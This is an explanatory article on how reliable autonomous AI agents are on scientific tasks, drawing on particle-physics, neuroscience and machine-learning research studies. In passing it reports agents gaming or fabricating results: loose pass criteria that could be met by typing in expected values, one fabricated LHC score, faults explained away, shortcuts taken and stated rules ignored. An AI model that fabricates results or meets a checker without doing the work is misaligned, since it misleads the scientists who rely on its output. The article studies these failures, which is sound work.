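# How reliable autonomous AI agents are on well-defined scientific tasks

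## What counts as a well-defined scientific task

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses tools and works towards a goal over many steps. Scientists have begun to give agents work that would otherwise take a student a week, such as running a simulation, reproducing the figures in somebody else's paper, or debugging the electronics that read out a detector. Some of this work has a clear goal and a result that a person or a program can check, while some has neither. This difference affects how often an agent gets the answer right and, even more, whether anybody can tell if the answer is right.

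One very small task in *SciFi* (Liu and Gonski, 2026) is to draw 10,000 random values from a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve) with mean 2.5 and standard deviation 0.7, fit a Gaussian to them, and save the fitted parameters in one file and a plot in another. *SciFi* describes an agent system of the same name, which Liu and Gonski built at the SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California and tested mostly on particle physics tasks.

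### Agents, scaffolds and runs

A chatbot would answer the fitting request once, probably with a short script for the person to run, whereas an agent would run the script itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a loop: plan how to make progress, act with the available tools, observe the outcome, and repeat. Under the report's definition, a system without this loop is not an agent. In the Gaussian fit, for example, the model might write a script and request its execution, only for the script to crash because a library is missing. The model would read the error message on its next turn and request installation of the library, and the second run would produce a file. Liu and Gonski list revision as a separate step after observation, and it probably matters most in fiddly work because first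 attempts so often crash.

The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, which supplies tools, memory and control flow, is called the scaffold; Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are examples. Reid and colleagues use "harness" for the part that drives the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, while Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the two words as synonyms. *Understanding the Architecture of Coding Agents* (2026) presents a research prototype whose loop takes only 18 lines of code, with a cap on iterations. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) models each action of a scientific agent as the joint product of model and scaffold, and counts the tools as part of the environment. Whether tools count as scaffold or environment, a success rate applies to a particular model in a particular scaffold, and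 the same model may do better or worse in different software.

*Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026), a paper on robots, describes a convention that coding agents also use, in which the task ends when the model responds without requesting a tool. By default, then, a closing message ends the task whether or not the promised file exists. Anthropic gives the example of a flight-booking agent that ends by saying "Your flight has been booked", although success depends on whether the database contains a reservation.

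A well-defined task therefore also needs a stopping criterion, the stated condition under which it counts as finished, and a checker, which decides whether the result meets that condition. The checker can be a program, a second model (SciFi uses one as a reviewer) or a person.

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at one task. A run can contain dozens of turns of the loop, with many failures and repairs, and still count as a single success. Two runs from the same starting point can end differently because a language model's output varies between runs.

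### Closed, semi-closed and open-ended tasks

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, the 1955 document that gave the field its name, calls a problem well-defined if a mechanical test can determine whether a proposed answer is valid. It adds that one could solve such a problem by trying every possible answer in order, but that this would be extremely inefficient. An AI agent chooses better candidate answers, but it still relies on the same kind of test to determine whether they are valid.

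Liu and Gonski use a narrower, more practical definition. Their closed-loop tasks are workflows in a particular domain with "clear objectives, explicit constraints, and verifiable stopping criteria". The starting point (data, initial conditions, or an existing code base) and the end point (a verifiable output or a target number) are fixed, and the agent chooses the steps in between. The Gaussian fit easily meets this definition.

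A semi-closed task lacks some of the end conditions. Liu and Gonski's example is firmware, the low-level design that runs on a detector's readout chips. In the hardest version, the agent had to write the code that connects a tested neural network to the incoming data, and also the simulation interface needed to test that code, which did not exist yet. Liu and Gonski still supplied a fixed verification script to keep the agent from fabricating a pass, so this task was more closed than a lot of real engineering.

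Only one of Liu and Gonski's tasks is open-ended. It comes from the LHC Olympics 2020, a community challenge to find traces of an unknown particle in simulated collision data. The score is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen signal event is ranked as more anomalous than a randomly chosen background event; guessing gives 0.5. The task description required a score above 0.78 and left the method to the agent. The agent's legitimate attempts scored between about 0.50 and 0.55 until it ran out of time. Liu and Gonski then added a method to the description, which had come from an earlier round with outside help, and the agent reached 0.854.

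But the target was the same number both times, and a program could check it, so the "open" version was closed under their own definition. It only lacked a known route to the target. "Open-ended" therefore covers two situations that a scientist would want to distinguish. In the first, nobody can state a test of success, so nobody can say how often the agent succeeds. In the second, the test exists but the route is unknown. The agent may well fail, but the failure is visible and wastes little besides computing time.

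The borders between these classes will not get much sharper. In *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems* (1973), Herbert Simon called the boundary between well and ill structured problems "vague, fluid and not susceptible to formalization", and in the LHC example, adding a paragraph of know-how moved a task across it. The terms can also mislead because papers use them differently. The survey *From AI for Science to Agentic Science* (2025) uses "closed-loop" for agents that run the whole cycle of discovery, from forming a hypothesis to validating it, but Liu and Gonski would call most of that cycle open-ended.

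### Why so much research work is closed

Liu and Gonski argue that a large part of scientific work takes a long time because each execution is custom, even though the goal is clear. Their examples are plots made for a particular purpose, optimisation that needs domain knowledge, and debugging data-acquisition systems. These tasks are easy to describe and to check afterwards, but hard to turn into a reusable procedure because the next dataset or computing cluster differs in some small way. Anyone who has struggled to install software on a shared cluster will find the claim plausible, but it rests on experience, and Liu and Gonski do not measure how much scientific work it covers.

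The "easy to check" half is more doubtful. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei lists tasks that are far easier to verify than to solve, such as a sudoku, but he also notes that many scientific hypotheses take far longer to verify than to propose. He adds that following someone else's data-processing code and confirming that it works can take as long as writing it, which matters here because data processing is work that scientists would like to hand over.

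His solution is for someone to prepare an answer key or a good set of tests before the agent starts, which makes the result easy to check. The Gaussian fit is easy to check because Liu and Gonski chose the true mean themselves. With a histogram from a real detector, the true mean is unknown, so a checker would have to judge how well the curve follows the bins or run a second analysis with different software. Such a task is still closed, but it is harder to check. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. One commenter adds that tasks that are merely expensive to verify should be automated much sooner than other hard-to-verify tasks.

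Checkable work also suits agents because of how companies train the models. According to Reid and colleagues, much of the recent gain in agents' abilities comes from training in which a program checks the model's result and rewards success. This method suits software engineering unusually well, since outputs are testable and errors surface quickly, but it suits law badly because only a qualified practitioner can judge the work. Computational science falls in between, because a script that crashes reveals an error quickly, while a wrong choice of background model may produce no visible error.

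### What the Gaussian fit's criterion lets through

A SciFi task description has three parts, and the last two are required. Liu and Gonski wrote three descriptions of the Gaussian fit task, one short and two longer, all with the same expectation. In the short one, they ask for ROOT, the standard data-analysis software in particle physics.

| Part | Purpose | The Gaussian fit, short version |
|---|---|---|
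| Context | What the agent has at the start: data, background knowledge, software, constraints | Empty |
| To-do | The work | Draw 10,000 values, fill a ROOT histogram, fit a Gaussian, write the parameter file and the plot |
| Expectation | The stopping criterion | The parameter file has entries for mean, sigma and height; the mean lies between 2.4 and 2.6 and sigma (the standard deviation) between 0.6 and 0.8; the plot is a valid image of more than 1 KB |

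A program could check every item here, but the tolerances are loose. The standard error of a mean, the typical distance between the average of a sample and the true value, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the sample size, which here is 0.7/√10,000 = 0.007. The criterion allows an error of 0.1, or about 14 standard errors. For sigma, the standard error is roughly 0.7/√20,000 = 0.005, so the criterion allows about 20. A correct run will almost never fail by chance, but many incorrect ones will pass. An agent that drew 1,000 values instead of 10,000 would have a standard error of 0.022 on the mean and would still pass practically every time, as would one that drew from a distribution centred on 2.45.

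Checking the third number in the file, the height of the fitted curve, could have revealed the short sample, because the height grows with the number of values. With the binning in the longer descriptions (100 bins between −1 and 6), the height should be about 399 for 10,000 values and about 40 for 1,000. But the expectation requires only that an entry for the height exist.

An agent could also meet the criterion as written more crudely, without drawing any random numbers or running a fit. The to-do already contains the figures 2.5 and 0.7, so the agent could type them into a file with any value for the height and supply any picture of sufficient size. Nothing in Liu and Gonski's account suggests that their agent did this, but checking the criterion would not have revealed it.

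Given the short description, the agent used matplotlib, a common Python plotting library, instead of ROOT. It passed because the expectation it was graded against did not mention ROOT. Anthropic advises that a good task is one on which two experts would independently reach the same verdict. By that standard, even this small task was less well defined than it looked, because a physicist who wanted the two fitted numbers would accept the result, while a colleague whose next program reads ROOT histograms would reject it.

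### Can do it, does it every time, does it alone

A report that an agent "can do" a task may mean that the agent has done it at least once, that it does it in every run or nearly every run, or that it does it without human supervision. A single success proves the first claim but is little evidence for the other two.

Liu and Gonski write that SciFi gives "robust and verifiably correct results across all scientific tasks considered here". They report that every test of the basic tasks, which span 15 families including the Gaussian fit, succeeded without human intervention, and they give the number of iterations and the time taken. This is decent evidence that the agent can complete these tasks alone. It is weak evidence that the results are "robust", because they give no pass rate over repeated runs of each task. The open-ended version of the LHC task also failed outright.

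Consistency has to be measured separately from capability because a more capable agent is not necessarily more consistent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) evaluated 15 models on two benchmarks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which in their usage includes consistency from run to run. They point out that an average success rate hides differences in consistency. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time on ten routine analyses. One always completes the same eight and fails the other two, while the other fails each of the ten at random, one time in five. A scientist can learn which two analyses to withhold from the first agent, but she has to check all of the second agent's work.

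Whether an agent works alone is a separate question. According to Reid and colleagues, the software around a model can include approval checkpoints, where the agent waits for a person to agree to its next action. In an unattended run, no person intervenes between the task description and the final output. Some reported successes do not meet that standard. In one version of the LHC task, SciFi reached an AUC of 0.830, but a person had extracted the input features by hand partway through, and outside suggestions had reshaped the task description between attempts. The result is useful, but it does not show that SciFi can complete the task unattended.

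A person in the loop also checks things that nobody wrote down. Someone who opened the Gaussian plot would probably notice at a glance that it wasn't made with ROOT. If nobody looks, the written criterion is the only check, and whatever it misses becomes a silent error, a wrong result that looks right. This hardly matters for a fit whose answer everyone already knows, but it matters much more when the next program uses the parameter file as input and nobody opens the plot.

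## Judging whether a task can be handed over

Whether an agent left alone for a day will produce a correct result depends largely on the task. The agent is likely to succeed when it can measure its own progress, its inputs are fixed and complete, checking the result takes much less effort than producing it, few stages depend on earlier ones, and it can undo its mistakes. Few real tasks have all five properties, but a scientist can often add a missing one, for example by labelling some data or giving the agent a copy of the files to work on.

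### Why the five properties matter

If each of an agent's attempts produces a score, such as the error on labelled data, the agent can keep the changes that improve the score and drop the others. Without a score, it has to judge for itself whether each version is better than the last, and if its judgement is poor, more attempts will not help. The agent also needs the score during the run. If only the scientist has the answer key, she can check afterwards whether the agent failed, but the agent can't use the key to do better.

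Complete inputs matter because an agent in an unattended run has nobody to ask. If a column of numbers has no units, the agent will probably pick a likely unit and carry on, and another run may pick a different one. The inputs should also stay the same during the run. If somebody updates the database while the agent is editing its code, the agent can't tell which change affected the result.

Handing over a task saves little time if checking the result takes as long as doing the work. When checking is quick, even an unreliable agent is useful, because a scientist can start five runs and keep one that passes. If each check takes her two days, she needs an agent that gets it right the first time.

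Tasks with many stages are risky because an error in one stage can affect the later ones. Even if seven stages were independent and each succeeded 90% of the time, all seven would succeed in fewer than half of runs. A long task also fills the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take into account at once. The initial instructions then compete with hours of program output and error messages.

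Finally, trial and error only works if mistakes do little lasting damage. A crashed script wastes a minute, but an agent that overwrites the only copy of the raw data can't try again. On a computer, a scientist can prevent most lasting damage by giving the agent a copy of the data and an isolated machine that holds no passwords to other systems. This is harder in a laboratory, where used-up samples can't be recovered.

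### A fly experiment in seven stages

In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) assigned agents the complete analysis of a fruit fly experiment and graded each stage separately. The stages differ in what the agent could measure and how much they depend on earlier work, so the results test several of these properties.

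The experiment uses optogenetics, a technique in which light of a particular wavelength changes the activity of chosen neurons in genetically modified animals. The scientists want to know whether the light changes how long a walking fly keeps each leg on the ground. They film about ten flies at a time in a circular arena, at about 150 frames per second. The full dataset has 44 videos, four for each of ten genetic lines and four for a control group. An agent received a small part of it, typically three videos, and had to write code that would also work on the rest.

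The scientists estimated that an expert needs between a few hours and several months to build one stage. The agents' solutions averaged 447 lines of code per stage, compared with 41 for the reference solutions in ScienceAgentBench, an earlier benchmark of scientific programming. This comparison may slightly exaggerate the difference in length, because reference solutions could be terser than code written by agents.

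Horstmann and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, GPT-5.4 in Codex, and each model in a third scaffold, Terminus-2. Each of these four combinations attempted each stage three times, with a limit of six hours per run.

The pass mark depended on an expert's own solution, which came from published methods for almost every stage. Where people had labelled the true answer, the agent had to come close to the expert's score on those labels:

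score(agent, labels) ≥ (1 − ε) × score(expert, labels)

Where no labels existed, every output had to lie close to the expert's:

maxᵢ |agentᵢ − expertᵢ| ≤ ε

The tolerance ε differs between stages, and the team chose it with scientists from the field. For the classifier that detects walking, ε was 0.05, so the agent needed at least 95 per cent of the expert's accuracy. For body tracking, ε was zero. In the final statistics, the agent had to decide whether each of ten lines differed from the control group at two walking speeds and three significance thresholds. All 60 yes-or-no answers had to be right, with some leeway for borderline p-values. For stages graded video by video, a run passed only if it met the mark on at least 95 per cent of the videos.

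The table counts passes under these strict rules. The last two columns cover only Claude Code and Codex, which also attempted the whole analysis in one go.

| Stage | What the agent could measure while working | Alone, all four agents | Alone, Claude Code and Codex | Within the whole analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Body tracking: follow each fly through the video | Nothing; it had no labelled frames | 0 of 12 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
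| Registration: convert positions to millimetres | Only format and consistency | 8 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Keypoint tracking: locate 21 points on each fly's body | Error on labelled images, with a target | 9 of 12 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 6 |
| Feature computation: calculate 16 measures of movement from given equations | Only format and consistency | 10 of 12 | 6 of 6 | Not gradable |
| Behaviour classification: detect walking | Accuracy on labelled frames | 11 of 12 | 5 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
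| Gait segmentation: decide when each leg touches the ground | Error on a small labelled set | 2 of 12 | 0 of 6 | Not gradable |
| Statistical comparison | Only format and consistency | 8 of 12 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 |

Some of the stages that take experts longest went well. Several of the agents' keypoint trackers and walking classifiers matched or beat the expert's.

The verdicts were also fairly consistent, since 73 per cent of the 40 agent-task pairs ended the same way in all three runs, but that figure includes pairs that failed every time. A count from the results table shows that 12 pairs passed all three runs and 17 failed all three.

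The verdicts on two stages depend heavily on the chosen tolerance. Horstmann and colleagues regraded everything with the tolerance ε halved and then doubled, and 88 and 92 per cent of the verdicts, respectively, stayed the same. Most of the changes were in feature computation, which drops from 10 passes to none with half the tolerance, and gait segmentation, which rises from 2 to 8 with double the tolerance. For most features the original tolerance was already only 1 per cent of the feature's standard deviation, so the stricter tolerance may not matter to a biologist. Still, it means little to say that the agent can do a stage until someone has worked out how much error the next stage can tolerate.

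For gait segmentation, the agents tuned their code on hand-made labels, but the grading program compared their results with the output of the expert's algorithm. An agent could therefore lose marks for following the hand labels more closely than the algorithm did. This mismatch may account for some of the failures.

### Why body tracking failed

The four agents failed at body tracking by a wide margin. The score for this stage is the error of the expert's tracker (Ctrax, a program from 2009) divided by the error of the agent's, and a score of 1 is a pass. The agents averaged between 0.005 and 0.044. A score of 0.02 means the agent's error was about 50 times the expert's.

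The task description gave a formula for the error, which combined the distance between the predicted and true positions of each fly's head and abdomen with a penalty for confusing one fly with another. But the agents did not have the true positions, so they could not calculate their error.

Agents improved their work more reliably when they could compute their error at any time. Eight body-tracking runs produced more than one version, and in six of them the agent submitted a version that was worse than an earlier one. In four of those six, the submission was worse than the agent's first attempt. In keypoint tracking, where the agents could compute their error at any time, every run with several versions ended better than it began, and in 9 of 11 the agent submitted its best version.

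Without labels, a scientist would check the tracked positions by drawing them over the video. Claude Code and Codex let the model view images, and the agents did try this. Horstmann and colleagues found that on every task where agents looked at images, failed inspections outnumbered those that led to an improvement. In some cases the picture lacked the information the agent needed. In others the agent overlooked a visible fault, or noticed it and explained it away. In one run, Codex had to rotate pictures of single flies so that they all pointed up, but a bug in the rotation code left them crooked. The agent looked at a picture, decided that the wings were interfering with the measurement of orientation, and added a filter for darker pixels. The next picture was just as crooked, but the agent judged it acceptable and trained a model on such pictures.

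Horstmann and colleagues offer two explanations for the failure, which their study cannot fully separate. One is that the stage needs sustained visual reasoning, because the agent must distinguish flies that touch or overlap. The other is that agents fail when they have to devise their own criterion.

Keypoint tracking is the best evidence that agents do worse when a task has no stated grading criterion. Agents usually solved this vision problem, which had a target median error of half a pixel. In an early version, the task description did not state how the result would be graded, and the agents' solutions tended to be poor. After the team added the error measure and a target, the agents began to check their own performance against the target. The vision problem itself did not change, but the paper gives no scores for the early version.

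Other stages count against this explanation. Registration, feature computation and the statistical comparison also gave the agent no score to improve, yet agents passed 26 of 36 runs. Those stages came with equations or a detailed procedure, so an agent that followed the instructions carefully had few decisions left to make. In gait segmentation, agents could measure their error, but they nearly always failed. In keypoint tracking, agents used the labels to train their models as well as to measure their errors.

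A simple experiment, giving the agents a few hundred labelled frames and a scoring program for body tracking and changing nothing else, would help show how much of the failure came from the missing criterion and how much from the difficulty of the problem. Horstmann and colleagues did not run it. The missing criterion probably explains why the agents' versions did not improve and why they submitted the wrong ones, while the difficulty of the problem probably explains why no run came close to the pass mark. The difference matters to a laboratory that wants to hand over such a task, because an afternoon of labelling would fix the first problem and might do nothing for the second.

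Body tracking also shows that a task can be hard for the agent but easy for a person to check. Anyone who watches a few seconds of the tracked video will see markers floating beside the flies. Agents usually computed features correctly, but mistakes there are harder to spot, because a wrong velocity looks like any other number, and without a reference solution the scientist would have to recompute it. Tracking therefore suits short runs with a person checking the video between them, while feature computation suits a long unattended run, after which someone tests the code on a few cases worked out by hand.

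### Why stages that worked alone failed together

Claude Code and Codex also attempted the whole analysis, with a 24-hour limit. One version of the task description included instructions for all seven stages, while the other gave only the data and the final question. None of the 12 runs got the final statistics right.

Errors inherited from earlier stages explain only part of the drop. The grading program tested the keypoint trackers and walking classifiers on separate data, so bad body tracking could not have lowered their scores. Yet keypoint tracking fell from six passes out of six to one when the agents did the stages together. Nearly half of the keypoint and walking models from these combined runs did not follow the required interface, so the program could not evaluate them. The agents made no such mistakes when they did each stage on its own with exactly the same instructions.

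The agents also took shortcuts, even though they had plenty of time left. Claude Code trained its keypoint models for fewer passes through the data. Codex left out data augmentation (training on altered copies of the images), which it had used every time it worked on keypoints alone. Codex spent an average of about one hour on the whole analysis, while its average times for the seven separate stages total 2.4 hours. Claude Code spent 5 hours, compared with about 8 for the separate stages.

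To find where the analysis went wrong, Horstmann and colleagues replaced some of the agents' intermediate results with correct ones and reran the rest of the agents' code. The final score is the share of genetic lines for which every answer is right.

| Input to the agent's code | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own results throughout | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Correct body tracking | 0.53 | 0.33 |
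| Correct results for everything before the statistics | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| Statistics as a separate task | 1.00 | 0.73 |

Giving the agents correct body tracking, their worst stage, barely helped, so other stages were also limiting their performance. When they were given correct results for every stage before the statistics, both agents did nearly as well as they do on the statistics alone. Most of the remaining loss in performance must therefore have come from the stages between tracking and statistics, several of which the same agents had handled well one at a time.

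Across the 12 runs, the agents found 1 of 48 lines with a significant effect. These failures would also have been easy to overlook, because an agent that misses an effect still writes a tidy file with a p-value above the threshold. A scientist who reads only that file would conclude that the light made no difference.

Splitting the work therefore seems wise, with one run per stage and a check between stages. The study supports this only indirectly, because each separate stage started from correct inputs. Nobody tested a chain of runs in which each starts from the agent's earlier output. Such a chain would still need a person or existing software to do the body tracking.

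Some of the agents' mistakes did little harm only because the agents could start again. In four cases, Claude Code or another agent stopped a training job after overestimating its running time by a factor of 13 to 42. In one case, only 11 minutes had passed, but the agent mistook 458 minutes of processor time, which is added up across many cores, for elapsed time. It restarted the training and lost little. Later in the same run, and in one other run, Claude Code tried to stop one of its own scripts with a command that matched every process mentioning the script's name. That included the agent's own process, so the agent shut itself down and the run ended.

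### Bugs in the answer key

The expert solutions also contained errors. In registration, every agent repeatedly failed on the same few videos, and the team traced this to flipped coordinates in the reference solution. In feature computation, the team found a bug in how the reference code handled angles, as well as mistakes in the scientists' feature definitions that had survived several rounds of peer review. For two other features, the agents were right and the tolerance was too strict. When different agents fail the same item in the same way, it is worth checking the answer key before blaming the agents.

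Several of the team's other lessons concern details missing from the task descriptions. The first description did not specify the length of the velocity output. Velocity is calculated from the difference between neighbouring frames, so a video of *n* frames gives *n* − 1 values, and agents filled the gap in different ways. The first description of the statistics did not define a sample, so agents pooled the data differently, sometimes with good reason. The expert's code also dropped some steps of the flies' walk using a rule missing from the description. The team removed this rule from the reference because an agent could hardly be expected to guess it.

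Too much detail in a task description also caused problems. When the body-tracking description explained every helper file, agents spent their effort on the video format instead of the flies. When the gait description mentioned that the expert had set a threshold for each leg, agents used only similar methods. After the team deleted the hint, some agents trained a model instead. An early registration task required the output to list the trajectories in a certain order, only to make grading easier. The team dropped this requirement and wrote a grading program that matched the trajectories itself. They also recommend that several people, including experts in the field, review the description and the reference solution.

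The pass rates somewhat overstate how reliable agents would be on a task that a laboratory hands over for the first time. Experts had repeatedly revised the tested tasks after watching earlier agents fail, while the laboratory would have only a first draft. The results also come from a single type of experiment and from models that both companies have since replaced.

### When the task needs a new idea

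A measurable criterion helps much less when nobody knows a method that meets it. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) took five machine learning papers that major conferences had singled out in 2025 and removed each paper's new method, but kept its data, its scoring programs and the older methods it had improved on. An agent then had to find its own method that beat the older ones. It could run the scoring program at any time, much as in keypoint tracking. An agent based on GPT-5 beat the older methods in only 1 of 15 runs, though in that run it also beat the original paper's method.

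Open-ended research lacks even a scoring program. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the "personas" that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when the data fed to a certain kind of model no longer resemble its training data. Claude Opus 4.8, running in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had six days and $3,000 of model use for each question, plus computing time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results as conference reviewers.

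The agents did all the engineering. They debugged rented computers, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete manuscripts. The team stepped in only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for a more readable text. But the reviewers rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents had trouble choosing what to do. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents tested promising ideas on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, dropped them when the first results were weak, and wrote up the failures as findings. David Africa, one of the reviewers, told Kirgis and colleagues that the agent replaced each idea it dropped with a smaller and duller one.

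The agents could send drafts to a second model that acted as a reviewer, but in about fifteen rounds, none of its reviews recommended acceptance. The reviews included many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but listed them among minor complaints. The agents fixed the minor points and added caveats, but never started again with a better experiment. In keypoint tracking, an agent could see within minutes whether a change had reduced the error, whereas ten "weak reject" verdicts in a row don't show whether a revision helped. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the reviewing model saw only bad papers, so nobody knows whether it would have accepted a good one.

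Two papers are a small sample. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the manuscripts, and they had already answered the same questions in their own way. Several team members disclose that they are known for doubting that AI research will soon automate itself. However, repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex produced much the same failures. Newer models may do better. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports scores of 10 per cent for Opus 4.8 and 65 per cent for GPT-6 Astra on Terminal-Bench Science, a set of 70 tasks from real research workflows, though the second figure comes from the developer. Those tasks consist of work such as analysing data and fitting models, so the higher score is better evidence that an agent can analyse a fly video than that it can come up with a research idea.

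Both manuscripts also ran to a tenth page, over the conference's nine-page limit, even though the limit was in the agents' instructions and a short script could have checked it. A measurable criterion is of little use unless something checks it during the run. Kirgis and colleagues found that the agents acknowledged such rules early on but ignored them later, as the runs grew longer.

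## Describing the task: how much context to give

In an unattended run, the agent has only the task description, the files it can open and whatever its model learned in training. A short description takes a minute to write, but the agent has to work out everything else. Step-by-step instructions avoid this, but an expert has to spend time writing them, and any mistake in them affects every run.

Liu and Gonski compared three styles of task description in SciFi. A simple description is a few sentences of plain language. For a structured one, a language model expands the same request into numbered steps and adds settings for the scaffold. An exhaustive one contains step-by-step guidance from a human expert or a stronger commercial model. For the Gaussian fit, the exhaustive version specified the random seed and the folder where ROOT might already be installed. In most tests the agent ran on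 Gemma 4, a Google DeepMind model that anyone can download.

### Where a short description was enough

The 15 families of basic tasks included reading files, plotting, training small neural networks and installing software. Every test succeeded with every style, but simple descriptions often needed the fewest iterations (turns of the agent's loop) and the least time. Liu and Gonski suspect that extra instructions restrict the agent's search when the goal is already clear. Some of the difference may also come from the agent doing less work, since only the simple version of the Gaussian fit let it skip ROOT.

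Structured descriptions did save time when the agent had to install software or use ROOT. They pointed it to a "skill", a stored note on how to set up the software on that computer. The agent could have worked this out by trial and error, but it would have been slow.

The firmware tasks were harder. A neural network counts clusters in the signal from a drift chamber, a type of particle detector, and the agent had to write the wrapper that feeds it data. Each signal arrives as 20 batches of 25 values. The first part of the network turns each batch into 90 bits, and the wrapper has to collect all 20 results and pass the combined 1,800 bits to the second part at the right moment. In the partial version, the agent filled in the missing logic of an existing wrapper, while in the from-scratch version it started with empty files for both the wrapper and the simulation interface.

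| Firmware task | Description | Iterations | Time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial | Simple | 48 | 532 |
| Partial | Structured | 31 | 334 |
| Partial | Exhaustive | 114 | 1,422 |
| From scratch | Rough hint | 922, over seven runs | 13,476 |
| From scratch | Simple | 20–66 | 230–759 |
| From scratch | Exhaustive | 88 | 898 |

On the partial task, the agent took about four times as long with the exhaustive description as with the structured one. But Liu and Gonski give only one figure for each style, and repeated runs can differ a lot. With the simple description of the from-scratch task, the number of iterations ranged from 20 to 66. The gap between 31 and 48 iterations could therefore easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the 114.

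For the from-scratch task, the paper's text and table conflict. Liu and Gonski write that exhaustive instructions led to fewer iterations, faster convergence, less fluctuation and higher success rates. But in their table, the exhaustive description took 88 iterations, more than any run with the simple description, and there are no success rates to compare. Their claim about speed holds only against the rough hint, which may be the comparison they had in mind.

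The "simple" description was also fairly detailed. It included the batch size, the 90-bit results and the 1,800-bit store, while the rough hint left these out and pointed the agent to the existing files. With the hint, the agent passed only on its seventh run, after almost four hours in total, even though each run started with notes from the earlier failures. The text of the paper mentions 13 attempts. One paragraph about the flow of data therefore saved the most time, and the firmware's designer could probably write it from memory. The exhaustive version added compiler warnings, the exact form of a function call and the order of the steps, with no visible gain in speed.

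### One search, described three ways

The search for an unknown particle in the LHC Olympics data needed a description much longer than a paragraph. *The LHC Olympics 2020* (Kasieczka, Nachman and colleagues, 2021) explains that participants developed their methods on one dataset and then tested them on "black boxes", which contained an unknown anomaly or none at all. Liu and Gonski described the search to their agent in three ways and each time measured the AUC, which is the chance that a random signal event outranks a random background event. Only 834 of the million events in the first black box are signal, so even with an AUC of 0.885, an average of about 115,000 background events outrank each signal event.

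| Version | What the agent received | Iterations and time | AUC, development data | AUC, first black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | Raw data, a few hints and a target of 0.78 | 114; 3.7 hours | 0.501 (failed) | None |
| Interactive | Help from a person, and a new description after failed attempts | 160; 9 hours | 0.830 | 0.886 |
| Guided | Finished features and a complete method | 46; 1.5 hours | 0.854 | 0.885 |

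The open description already included the signal particle's mass, advice to exploit the peak it makes in the mass spectrum, and the score an autoencoder reaches, about 0.66. An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress and reconstruct ordinary events, so that unusual ones stand out. Apart from one fabricated result, nearly everything the agent tried, including its own autoencoder, scored about 0.5.

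Liu and Gonski conclude that the goal was too open for this agent, but a technical fault is another possible cause. According to the later, interactive description, a single column of the data, the transverse momentum of the second jet (a jet is a spray of particles), has an AUC of 0.807, so sorting the events by that column would have met the target. If the agent's autoencoder did no better than chance where 0.66 is normal, its features or code may have been faulty, and a better choice of method would not have fixed that.

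In the interactive version, an autoencoder reached an AUC of 0.665, which tuning raised to 0.717. CWoLa ("classification without labels") then reached 0.793. It splits the events by mass into a region where the signal should be concentrated and one with little signal, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart. Because ordinary events look much the same in both regions, the classifier mostly learns what distinguishes the signal. Combining CWoLa with a second kind of autoencoder raised the AUC to 0.830.

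The guided version condenses all this into about 50 lines. They specify a mass cut of 3,200 GeV, 300 decision trees, the autoencoder's layers, the five columns it reads and the 70:30 weighting of the two scores. The agent had to write one script and run it. This was much faster, although the paper's log of the run shows 25 iterations and 15 minutes, which doesn't match the table. On the black box, the result was no better than in the interactive version.

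Finding the method took 160 iterations, eight or nine hours of running time and an unrecorded amount of human effort, all of which count against the time saved. The closed description saves time overall if a laboratory wants to repeat the analysis on new data, but not for a single search, because somebody has to solve the problem before anyone can write the description. In a real search, nobody would know the particle's mass beforehand either.

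Detailed instructions also pass on their author's mistakes. An earlier guided version specified the wrong columns for the autoencoder and scored 0.788, which still met the target. Even in the corrected version, the autoencoder takes as an input the combined mass of the two jets, the quantity in which physicists look for a peak. This probably contributed to sculpting, a fault that Liu and Gonski noticed and the agent did not. Sculpting occurs when the selection of events creates a bump in a smooth background, which can be mistaken for a new particle. *Reward-Driven Collider Physics Challenges for Self-Improving Agentic AI via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a version of the challenge that penalises sculpting, on which eight models scored from 0.203 to 0.911.

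Stronger models may also need less guidance. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2025) gave the same LHC Olympics data to teams of agents based on several OpenAI models, including GPT-5. According to *AI Agents Can Already Autonomously Perform Experimental High Energy Physics* (2026), those agents chose sensible strategies, such as combining a search for bumps with CWoLa, without explicit instructions. SciFi's failed open run is therefore weak evidence about what agents in general can do with an open description.

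### Supplying tools instead of instructions

A scientist can also give the agent tested software for the difficult steps. *HEPTABENCH* (Menzo, Roman and colleagues, 2026) presents a framework for changing one part of an agent's set-up at a time, and applies it to a long calculation about a hypothetical particle that interacts only with muons. Collisions produce other particles, and some of these decay into the hypothetical particle, which then travels to a detector more than 100 metres away. The agent has to predict how many decays the detector would record for each mass and coupling strength, and find the range of couplings that gives at least three decays.

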